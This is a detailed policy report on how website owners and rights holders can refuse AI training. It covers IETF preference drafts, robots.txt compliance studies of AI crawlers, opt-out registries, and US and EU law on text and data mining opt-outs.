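The IETF's AI Preferences working group started on this problem nearly two years before Kelley's proposal. One of its two main drafts is a vocabulary that defines the uses a site can permit or refuse, and the other, the "attachment" draft, specifies how to connect those preferences to web pages. In August 2025 *IETF AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from Open Future, the think tank that wrote the original vocabulary proposal, reported that the group hoped to bring both drafts close to a final call for consensus. In September 2026 the vocabulary was on its eighth revision and still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus.

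Keller and Thomson's (2026) draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines AI training as using material to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. This covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, since both change parameters, but excludes models that only classify, rank or score. A second category covers material that a system feeds to a generative model during use, and a third covers search, which must link to the original page. If a site does not mention a category, that category's value is "unknown", and the draft does not specify what a developer should then assume.

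Under the draft, if one source allows training and another refuses it, the refusal prevails, although a contract can override both. Keller and Thomson state that the recipient of a preference chooses whether to follow it, because the standard only ensures that sender and recipient understand it the same way.

The working group has not decided whether to keep a passage that would require a developer who distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, or at least to indicate which uses are consistent with them. The requirement would matter to a regulator because it would create a record of refusals when the model is released.

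The attachment draft uses a new line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which an owner can place in a robots.txt group or in a page's HTTP header, the technical information sent with every web download. Here a wildcard group does count, so one line under `User-Agent: *` refuses training to every crawler without a group of its own. Each crawler's software must first be updated to recognize the line. The proposal was still circulating in August 2026 in a newer version, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026).

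Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, criticised the October announcements soon afterwards in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). She points out that Kelley's text has no standing in the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 such individual drafts a year. The working group may adopt it, fold it into the attachment draft or leave it alone. But if the largest AI and search companies implement it and site owners rewrite their files to match, it may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

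Cooper also objects that Google and Microsoft supported a shared signal that covers only training, when they could have given publishers a simple way to allow search while refusing training. The working group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, and the two companies together run almost the entire search market. Publishers are now at least as worried about AI systems that retrieve their articles and answer readers directly, which the signal does not address.

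The criticism about process seems to me less weighty than the one about scope.

A publisher can use a signal that was adopted outside the normal procedure, but only to refuse the uses it was designed to cover. Developers can quickly decide what form a refusal takes, because a refusal has no effect until they choose to read it.

### One photograph on two websites

All of these signals apply to a location, meaning a site, a path or a download from a particular server, so they don't cover copies hosted elsewhere. Other signals are attached to the work itself and can stay with it when somebody copies it.

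Suppose a photographer publishes a picture of a heron and takes every available precaution. The site's robots.txt file contains the shared group, refusing training on everything. The photographer has also written a refusal into the image's metadata, the hidden text that records the camera and the date, and registered a digital fingerprint of the picture. A travel blog then copies the photograph, and its publishing software shrinks the file and removes the metadata. A developer's crawler visits the blog, whose robots.txt file contains no training preference.

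The photographer's robots.txt file fails first, because the crawler reads the blog's file instead and finds no preference there. If the blog had explicitly allowed training, the developer would have found permission from someone with no right to give it. A refusal in an HTTP header also fails, because the photographer's server sends it and the blog's server does not. Nottingham and Krishnan add that many creators don't control a robots.txt file at all, since a social network's administrator decides for everyone who posts there.

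TDMRep, a protocol that publishers use to reserve text and data mining rights, does not attach the reservation to the photograph either, so a copy posted elsewhere loses it. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* explains that the reservation can sit in an HTTP header, in a web page's code or in a file on the site, together with a link to the owner's licensing policy.

The blog removed the picture's metadata, which would otherwise have stayed with the file. Websites routinely strip metadata to make files smaller and to protect privacy, since it can reveal where someone took a photograph. Plain text has no place to store metadata.

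A fingerprint can still identify a picture after its other identifying information is lost, because software computes it from the picture itself. In one such system, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), the software reduces an image to a small grid of greys and converts its broad pattern of light and dark into a short string of bits. A smaller or more compressed copy produces nearly the same string, so a program can recognise it by counting the bits that differ. Heavy cropping may change too many bits for a match. A program that allowed more bits to differ would catch the cropped copy but might also match a similar picture by a different photographer.

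A fingerprint identifies a photograph but doesn't record whether its owner allows AI training. To find out, a developer has to choose to look up the fingerprint in a database that links it to the owner's preference.

### Registries of refusals

One way to refuse AI training is to list a work in an opt-out registry. Spawning, a company founded by artists, built the best-known early example, the Do Not Train list. Stability AI agreed to respect the list when preparing its image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and Spawning reported in 2023 that it covered some 80 million images. That number measures demand among artists and the platforms that host their work. A regulator would need to know how many developers check the list before training and how many works they remove as a result, which the number doesn't show.

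In May 2024, OpenAI proposed Media Manager, a tool that would have let creators identify their works and specify whether OpenAI could train on them. The company aimed to have it in place by 2025 but missed that date. Even with the tool, creators would have had to repeat the process with every other developer, a problem that the shared robots.txt signal addresses for websites.

The European Commission has explored a public registry for AI training opt-outs. It awarded a contract for a feasibility study in April 2025, and the researchers used desk research, interviews and a survey, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found an EU-wide system technically feasible and recommended starting with a pilot, in which a central search tool would connect to the industry or national bodies that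 handle registrations. *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office (OPI), lists identifiers attached to works among the study's subjects. These would let a refusal apply to a photograph wherever it appeared.

Rightsholders would choose among the registry, robots.txt and the other methods, as Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains. An author who never registered would be no worse off than today. In its notice *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM, a trade association for academic publishers, accepts that a registry would help AI companies find refusals, but warns that it would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether companies comply. Participants in the 2024 workshop thought registries could work in a contained field such as commercial music, but doubted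 that they would work for the whole web.

A central tool for searching refusals could, unlike robots.txt, help a regulator monitor AI development. If developers had to submit fingerprints of their datasets before training, the tool's operator would have a log of who was preparing a training set, roughly how large it was and when they checked it. The AI Office might then learn of a training run before it began. Developers would probably object that the log revealed commercial secrets, and would prefer to download the list of refusals and check it privately, which would leave no log. Whether developers submit fingerprints or download the list matters more for oversight of frontier models than which type of fingerprint is used. Neither design gives the regulator much leverage, because the power to refuse belongs to the owner of each work.

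In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government favoured an opt-out, which would have made authors depend on tools like these. It has since dropped that preference. Britain's existing exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the heron photograph in Britain to train a commercial model still needs the photographer's permission, whether or not the photograph carries an opt-out signal.

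## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Crawlers that the leading AI developers run under their own names to collect training data mostly obey robots.txt. Programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user asked about it often do not, and nobody knows much about crawlers that give a false name or none at all. A page can also reach a training set without any visit from the developer, so a crawler's compliance protects a website less than its owner might expect.

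### How many sites refuse

Between one in eight and four in five sites refuse AI crawlers, depending on which sites are counted. News publishers refuse them most often. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 tracker from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covers about 500 publishers. In their robots.txt files, 41.3% refuse Common Crawl's CCBot and 38.1% refuse OpenAI's GPTBot. Half refuse none of the 63 AI crawlers on the tracker's list. Of the 250 that refuse at least one, 183 refuse more than ten.

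The share of sites that refuse AI crawlers is higher among the biggest news titles. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites refuse at least one of six training crawlers. Two years earlier, 61 of 106 such sites refused any AI crawler. Stricter measures give lower figures. Only 34% of the top 50 refused all 11 crawlers in the 2026 analysis, and FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted some AI crawler but only 39 blocked GPTBot completely.

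Far fewer sites refuse AI crawlers on the web at large. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 11,100 landing pages and found that 12.7% of sites disallow AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% disallow every bot with a wildcard. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, adds the two figures to say that four in ten sites block AI. But many of the wildcard sites may never have thought about AI, and under the shared signal that four developers backed in October 2026, a wildcard does not count as a refusal of training. Among sites that use Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, 17% block AI training, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*.

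Websites began refusing AI crawlers abruptly. OpenAI documented GPTBot in August 2023, and *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) counted almost 125,000 sites with a rule for it that month and 578,000 by November. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) weighted refusals by the amount of text they covered, which is closer to what developers care about than the number of sites. It found that within a year, restrictions had come to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and at least 28% of its most actively maintained sources.

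In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago tracked the robots.txt files of 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12% to 14% of the very largest sites fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the others. The share among the largest sites had stopped rising and begun to dip, although the audit had predicted that restrictions would keep increasing.

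Licensing explains part of the dip. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many belonged to publishers that had signed deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Other site owners seem to want their content crawled. Of 79 sites that expressly allowed GPTBot, some were shops, and some were popular sources of right-wing misinformation, whose owners may have wanted language models to absorb it.

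Some site owners also block AI crawlers late, or fail to block them by mistake. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a 2025 study of 582,281 robots.txt files by Cui, Zha and colleagues, found that popular sites took a median of 27 days to react to GPTBot, which OpenAI had announced, and 209 days to react to anthropic-ai, which had no official documentation. Seventy-four sites, including weather.com, had written `Disallow: *` where the standard requires `Disallow: /`, and common software reads the incorrect version as permission. Of the 98 sites the study found whose terms of service forbid AI training, only 43 fully disallowed GPTBot, and 18 gave full access to every AI training crawler in the comparison.

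### Artists who cannot edit the file

These counts mostly cover organisations with a web team. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists, recruited through professional networks, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. More than 97% wanted some way to keep crawlers off their sites. Because the survey reached artists through groups that were already discussing AI, it probably overstates how strongly artists in general feel, but this also makes the lack of awareness more surprising.

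Artists who wanted to refuse often did not use robots.txt. Of the 38 who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had never used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that eight hosting companies served more than three quarters of them. Most of the eight do not let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace, which hosts a fifth of the sites, offers a setting that refuses AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had turned it on. ArtStation hosts another fifth, and none of those sites refused them. Carbonmade refuses AI crawlers for every customer. As in Lawenda's five-country study, the refusal rate depends largely on the hosting company.

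### Training crawlers

IPTC's figures show that publishers treat a developer's training, search and user-triggered crawlers differently:

| Share of publishers refusing | Training | Search | User-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, 38.1% | OAI-SearchBot, 20.0% | ChatGPT-User, 24.8% |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, 37.5% | Claude-SearchBot, 19.3% | Claude-User, 18.3% |

The reason is commercial, since a search crawler may send readers back to the site, while a training crawler almost never does. TechnologyChecker (2026), a vendor's blog that analyses Cloudflare's data, calculated that in early 2026 Anthropic's crawler fetched 20,583 pages for every visitor it referred to a publisher. OpenAI's ratio was 1,255 to one.

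The best evidence on whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt comes from researchers who test their own websites, because they know exactly which rules the file contained and which crawlers visited. Liu and colleagues set rules on their own sites, and five training crawlers visited. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler obeyed the rules, but Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. Many of the 24 crawlers on the team's list never visited, so they went untested. The test also doesn't show how a crawler behaves on a site with a valuable archive, such as a newspaper's.

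In controlled tests reported in 2025, researchers changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots of all kinds for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* also says that the vast majority of AI companies' own training crawlers obey robots.txt, and it accuses companies that sell bot-blocking of selective framing. Known Agents has its own interest here because it offers publishers a robots.txt service, but university evidence supports its claim about the big training crawlers.

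The ScalePost figure that Abu-Fadel cites, 0.15% of about a billion requests, does not measure whether crawlers obey robots.txt, because it counts requests for the file itself, not for pages that the file disallows.

### Fetchers that act for a user

Most of the disobedience that researchers and companies have recorded involves these user-triggered programs. Liu and colleagues found that most of them ignored robots.txt, although ChatGPT-User obeyed it on their sites. But Cui and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User fetched disallowed addresses on their own server. They also tested five websites that publish unique, fast-changing information and refuse these bots, and ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot could still retrieve it.

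At the time, OpenAI promised in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. By August 2026, it had changed the documentation to say that the rules may not apply because a person starts the request (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). Perplexity takes the same view of its own user-triggered fetcher. Anthropic makes no such exception in its documentation and commits to having all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

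OpenAI's position has some merit. People don't expect a web browser to check robots.txt before opening a link, and a fetcher that opens one page for one reader resembles a browser more than it resembles a crawler that copies the whole site. But the publisher pays to serve the page either way, and a chatbot's user may see only a summary, without the advertisements and subscription request that a browser's user would see.

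In the first half of 2026, TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access, measured how often AI fetchers reached pages that robots.txt forbids. *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot each reached forbidden pages on roughly half of the European sites that had named them. Perplexity-User did so on 13% of European sites and 26% of North American ones. Claude-User's figures were 9% and 26%, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's promise to obey robots.txt. TollBit does not explain the gap between the continents. European law may make companies more careful, or the sites in the two samples may be set up differently.

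Some of Claude-User's apparent violations may have innocent causes. A crawler can take a day to register a new refusal. An impostor can also use a well-known crawler's name to avoid detection, so that the site's log attributes its visits to the wrong company. Such causes are unlikely to account for the apparent violations at a quarter of North American sites, but a count of log entries cannot settle the question.

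The figure that publishers quote most also comes from TollBit's reports. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites the finding that about 30% of AI bot scrapes violate explicit robots.txt instructions. The 30% is a share of all scrapes, while the figures for individual fetchers are shares of sites. A fetcher that serves millions of users will account for most of the 30% even if every training crawler obeys robots.txt, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers collect forbidden training data.

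A page that a chatbot fetches for a user may still end up in training data. OpenAI says it does not directly train on what its assistant retrieves, but Liu and colleagues point out that the text could still enter through logs of users' conversations, which OpenAI trains on when a user's settings allow it. Website owners cannot check whether this has happened.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had blocked its declared ones. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant retrieving a page for a person is not a crawler. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs access to pages. An outsider would need both companies' records to decide who was right.

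Some publishers no longer rely on robots.txt. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved. Their servers refuse to send pages to the blocked bots. Liu and colleagues found that server-level blocking protects a site better than robots.txt does, but that the commercial lists of AI crawlers were incomplete. Server-level blocking also could not stop Google from training on a site without removing the site from Google Search.

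### Routes that a server log misses

A server log identifies crawlers by the names they report, so a log with no visits from GPTBot shows only that no visitor used that name.

Undeclared crawlers are the most obvious gap, and no study can measure its size because these crawlers don't identify themselves. Declared crawlers are also becoming harder to follow. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), crawlers outside the nine busiest made 12.3% of the AI crawler requests that Cloudflare recorded in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.9% a year before. Googlebot made 23.8% of the requests, and nobody can tell from a log whether a visit served search, AI or both.

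Common Crawl is a larger gap, and researchers can measure it. Cui and colleagues compared the rules for GPTBot with those for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, on 17,124 sites that mentioned at least one of them. They found 1,583 sites that blocked GPTBot entirely but gave CCBot full access. One was elsevier.com, the site of a leading academic publisher, which also blocked Google-Extended. If OpenAI took those pages from Common Crawl, the publisher's log would show only a visit from CCBot, which the site allowed.

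That data came from April 2024, and publishers may have learned since. IPTC's publishers now refuse CCBot more often than any other crawler. But refusing it doesn't remove its earlier copies from Common Crawl's archive, and other datasets draw on them. Cui and colleagues found that FineWeb, a popular open training set built from Common Crawl, contains pages from sites that expressly restrict AI training. This can happen without any crawler breaking a rule.

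Some publishers have shut out archives that have nothing to do with AI because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archived copies. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 American local news sites now limit the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages. Larger publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, had done so earlier for the same reason. Readers and historians lose part of the record, and the publishers have no way to know whether any AI company was using the Archive's copies.

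A developer can also buy text from a company that has scraped it. The site's log will show the vendor's crawler, if the vendor declared one, but not the sale to the developer. Some vendors also work for search engines, price-comparison services and market researchers, so the owner can learn little from a vendor's visit about where the text will go.

Finally, crawlers collected many pages before publishers thought of refusing. OpenAI explained how to block GPTBot a decade into the data collection period it gives for GPT-6 Astra. Even a newspaper that added the rule that day had already published ten years of articles under a robots.txt file that did not mention AI.

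Cui and colleagues looked for signs of restricted text inside the models. They tested 2,622 sentences from nine kinds of website and concluded that closed models had memorised 382 of them and open models 93. For some American regional news sites that disallow AI crawlers, including al.com and pennlive.com, models produced sentences nearly identical to those in the original articles. The sites' refusal had not kept their text out of the models, but this does not show that a crawler disobeyed robots.txt, because the sentences could have come from Common Crawl, from a site that reprinted the article, or from a visit made before the refusal.

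### Whether ignoring the file breaks American law

American courts have given robots.txt little legal force of its own. The clearest ruling came in December 2025, when a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI. Ziff Davis argued that by scraping pages the publisher's robots.txt files disallowed, OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The judge reasoned that a robots.txt file doesn't control access to a website, just as a "keep off the grass" sign doesn't control access to a lawn.

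An older decision supports the opposite view, but on unusual facts. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a Pennsylvania court accepted that a robots.txt file could count as an access control because the Internet Archive had built its system to honour the file and block access to the pages it covered. The plaintiff still lost, because the Archive's system had malfunctioned and the defendants had not circumvented anything.

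Federal anti-hacking law offers website owners little more. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court concluded that scraping pages anyone can open without a password is probably not unauthorised access. hiQ, the scraping company, later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A contract can therefore bind a scraper that has accepted it, but a robots.txt file is not a contract, and a crawler does not agree to its terms by reading it.

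Whether a developer's training on an article infringes copyright or counts as fair use does not depend on whether the site's robots.txt file refused crawlers. In the EU, by contrast, the code of practice for AI developers commits its signatories to follow robots.txt.

Publishers want Congress to close the gap. In September 2026, more than 300 media executives, from companies including Condé Nast and Hearst, were preparing to go to Washington to press for a law against bots that scrape without permission (Guaglione, 2026, *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*). In the meantime, the ruling against Ziff Davis gives publishers a second reason to block crawlers at the server, because a server that refuses to send a page comes much closer than a text file to the kind of measure the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects.

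### What a regulator could learn from the logs

A regulator could learn very little from one website's log, but a company like Cloudflare handles traffic to a great many websites. With access to such a company's records, a regulator could learn which declared crawlers are active, how much they collect and how often they enter sites that have refused them. It could then check, without the developer's help, whether a developer keeps its public promises.

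A regulator could also repeat the university experiments on a larger scale. With a few hundred ordinary-looking test sites, each with a known robots.txt rule, it could find out within weeks whether a declared crawler obeys. To rule out crawlers falsely using a company's name, the regulator would need to know which internet addresses each company's crawlers use. When Liu and colleagues checked, OpenAI, Meta and Apple published theirs, but Anthropic and ByteDance did not. Requiring every large developer to publish them would be a cheap improvement.

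The records would reveal much less about training runs. Developers crawl continuously, and a page collected in March might be used in a run in May, in a later one or in none. The volume of crawling is also a poor guide to the scale of training. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, ClaudeBot's share of AI crawler requests rose from 10.3% to 13.2%, while GPTBot's fell from 12.2% to 8.1%. This doesn't show that Anthropic was training more than OpenAI, because the shares also depend on the activity of every other crawler, and both companies have other sources of text. A sudden surge from a company with no known model might be worth asking the company about, but a developer could avoid such questions by downloading Common Crawl instead.

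Logs give site owners and regulators even less control over crawlers, because by the time a visit is logged, the crawler has the page. The owner can block the crawler from then on, but a regulator can act on the logged visits, however many there are, only if a law makes them an offence.

The developer's records are more useful than a website's logs. For each page in a training set, the developer's crawler could have stored the date of the visit and that day's robots.txt rules. A regulator could then pick a thousand pages at random, compare the stored rules with the copies of robots.txt that Common Crawl keeps, and see how many refusals the developer had overlooked. Pages that came from Common Crawl or a vendor would need the same entries. The regulator could use a website's log to check the developer's account of a particular visit, though the log could not reveal what was in the training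 set.

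## What has the European Union's legal opt-out achieved?

The European Union gives a copyright owner's refusal the legal force that American courts have mostly denied it. A developer that copies a work whose owner has opted out cannot rely on the exception for text and data mining, and a provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs. But no one has published evidence that these rules have changed what developers collect, and seven years after the directive, courts have not settled what counts as a valid opt-out.

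### From an exception to a duty

To train a model, a developer downloads, stores and cleans web pages, and under EU copyright law each copy made along the way needs either the owner's permission or an exception. Article 4 of the 2019 directive provides an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception covers commercial use and lets the miner keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

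Article 4(3) lets the owner opt out of the exception by expressly reserving the right in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for material online. Owners cannot opt out of the exception in Article 3, which covers universities and museums that mine works for scientific research.

Article 4 alone leaves enforcement to the copyright owner. If a developer ignores an author's reservation, the author has to sue in a national court and show that the developer copied the work, usually without having seen the training data. The AI Act added a public duty in Article 53(1)(c), which took effect in August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations, "including through state of the art technologies", as quoted in REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI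 Training on Copyrighted Works*.

Providers must have a policy and follow it. Under Recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office should not assess training data work by work. The office could therefore act against a provider whose crawlers routinely ignore robots.txt, but it is not expected to find out whether a particular novel was in the dataset.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, sets out what the policy should contain. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in July that, under Measure 1.3, signatories use crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. They also promise to follow other suitable signals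 that a standards body has adopted or an EU-level process has identified.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(3) of the directive | Anyone who mines works in the EU | Leave out reserved works or get permission | The owner, in a national court |
| Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | A policy for identifying and respecting reservations | The AI Office |
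| Measure 1.3 of the Code | Providers that signed | Follow robots.txt and other agreed signals | The AI Office, as part of supervising Article 53 |

These rules give the AI Office some leverage over training, but only where a rights owner has already opted out. If nobody has reserved the rights in a collection of virology papers, a provider may mine it, and the AI Office cannot reserve them on the owners' behalf.

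### The missing list of accepted signals

Robots.txt is the only signal that Measure 1.3 clearly covers. The Commission began a consultation in December 2025 to decide which others count. *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols*, by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, explains that the Commission wanted evidence on technical solutions beyond robots.txt. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, stakeholders would then discuss the candidates in workshops, and the Commission would publish a list of generally agreed solutions and review it at least every two years.

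The consultation closed on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than planned (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, 2026). The workshop followed on 2 June, and the Commission published a summary within about a week (CEPIC, *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). In July, the Commission told Parliament that it was still working with stakeholders to identify the solutions. It does not appear to have published the list by early December.

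A photographer who writes a refusal into an image's metadata therefore cannot know whether a signatory has promised to read it. It is also unclear whether signatories' promises cover the shared training signal that four companies backed in October 2026. The signal is placed in robots.txt, which signatories have promised to respect, but it does not name an actual crawler, and the IETF has not adopted it. All four companies say they will honour the signal, so the uncertainty matters mainly for other providers.

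The candidates also differ in which uses they let an owner refuse. Cloudflare's Content Signals, launched in September 2025, has separate settings for AI training, AI input (feeding a page to a model while it answers) and search. Really Simple Licensing, which American publishers support, has similar categories within a general category for all automated processing, and also lets owners attach payment terms. TDMRep and TDM·AI deal only with reservations under Article 4(3). Paul Keller of Open Future, who co-edits the IETF's vocabulary draft, describes the competition among the candidates in *LAION Round 2* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog.

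An owner might refuse "AI training" in one of these systems, meaning to reserve all text and data mining. A company that mines the page to train a program to sort news stories by topic may think the refusal covers only generative models. Keller argues that software can't act on refusals reliably at scale unless all the systems share a vocabulary, which a list of approved file formats would not provide.

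### What counts as machine-readable

German courts have gone furthest in deciding whether a refusal must be machine-readable. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles links to images and their captions for AI training. LAION's software had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether the image matched its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading of its content.

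The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, which made the agency's refusal irrelevant. The judges nevertheless remarked that a refusal in ordinary language probably counts as machine-readable. They reasoned that developers are expected under the AI Act to use state-of-the-art technologies to find refusals, and that these now include AI systems that can understand ordinary language.

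Hamburg's higher court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but set a stricter test for reservations. According to the law firm Garrigues, software must be able to find, interpret and apply a reservation reliably, because mining is itself automatic. LAION had argued on appeal that a reservation fails if a program might misread it. The court judged the agency's terms by the technology available when LAION made the copy in 2021, and was not persuaded that software could have acted on them then. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is reviewing the ruling.

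Both Hamburg courts made the validity of a refusal depend on what software can do, which has changed a great deal since 2021. The same sentence in a website's terms might have had no legal effect that year but have full effect now. OpenAI collected data for GPT-6 Astra from 2013 to 2026, so its training set could contain many pages with identical refusals that differ in legal effect depending on when each page was copied. A company that sells one of the world's best language models would also find it hard to argue that its software cannot understand a refusal written in English.

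Developers reasonably object that terms of use are often ambiguous. The agency in Kneschke's case banned all automated programs, although it presumably wanted search engines to find its pictures. Even if a model parses such a ban correctly, it may be unclear whether the owner meant to refuse AI training. Reading every site's terms, and rereading them whenever they change, would also take far more work than checking a file in a fixed location.

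### An opinion from the Court of Justice

The EU's highest court now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals and complains that Google used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes Like Company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary of the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned.

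On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general, whose role is to advise the judges on how to decide, recommended that the court decline to answer the case's two questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Like Company relied on the special right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their articles, and Szpunar does not consider training an online use. There was also no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles.

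Szpunar discusses training anyway, for completeness, and warns that some of these views are provisional. He concludes that training involves reproduction, the legal term for copying. Without a reproduction, an owner would have nothing to reserve under Article 4(3).

Szpunar concludes that the TDM exception does, as a rule, cover those copies, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Spanish-language press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Some lawyers have argued for a narrower reading based on the "three-step test", an international rule that copyright exceptions must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar considers each step and finds no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

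*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the exception's two conditions. A developer must have lawful access, so it may not collect from obvious pirate libraries or get around technical barriers, and it must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to opt out. Terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, which is close to the Hamburg appeal court's test, applied to newer crawlers.

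Owners also need a way to check that developers respect their refusals. Szpunar points to the training-data summary that the AI Act requires, but a summary as general as OpenAI's gives an owner with a valid reservation no evidence for a lawsuit.

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court. The judges have begun deliberating but had not ruled by early December 2026. If they follow his advice, they will not address training and will leave the validity of the opt-out to another case. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais notes in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that Hungarian courts have already sent the court two more cases on generative AI, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*.

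### Training outside the EU

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a country's copyright law governs only copying that takes place there. An American company that downloads and processes European articles in Texas may not make a copy that EU copyright law covers. Getty Images met this problem in Britain, where it dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

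Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that the AI Act regulates any model that a company makes available to users in the EU and tries to extend its copyright duties to training done elsewhere. Under Recital 106, a provider should comply wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards abroad.

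A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a provider could argue that this law does not apply to copies made in Texas, so its policy need not cover them. The Commission could answer that the Article specifically mentions reservations, and that the duty would mean very little if providers could escape it by training abroad. Szpunar treats whether EU copyright law applies to foreign training as one of the questions that do not need an answer in *Like Company*, so a ruling in that case is unlikely to settle it.

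If the Commission's reading prevails, it could matter well beyond Europe. A frontier training run is too expensive to repeat for one market, so a provider that wants to sell in the EU would probably honour European reservations in the single model it trains for everyone. The alternative is to keep the model out of the EU.

### Objections under data protection law

People who appear in training data have a separate way to refuse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Developers cannot ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". This basis applies only if the company needs the data and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Those people have a right to object to the processing.

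The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can justify training on personal data. The board listed measures that would help a developer meet the legitimate-interest test, including skipping websites that object through robots.txt and keeping an opt-out list that people could join before the developer collects any data. A robots.txt file written to protect a publisher's articles may therefore also protect the people named in them.

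Data protection authorities have stronger powers over training than copyright owners do. The European Data Protection Board's opinion says an authority could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive gives copyright owners no comparable remedy.

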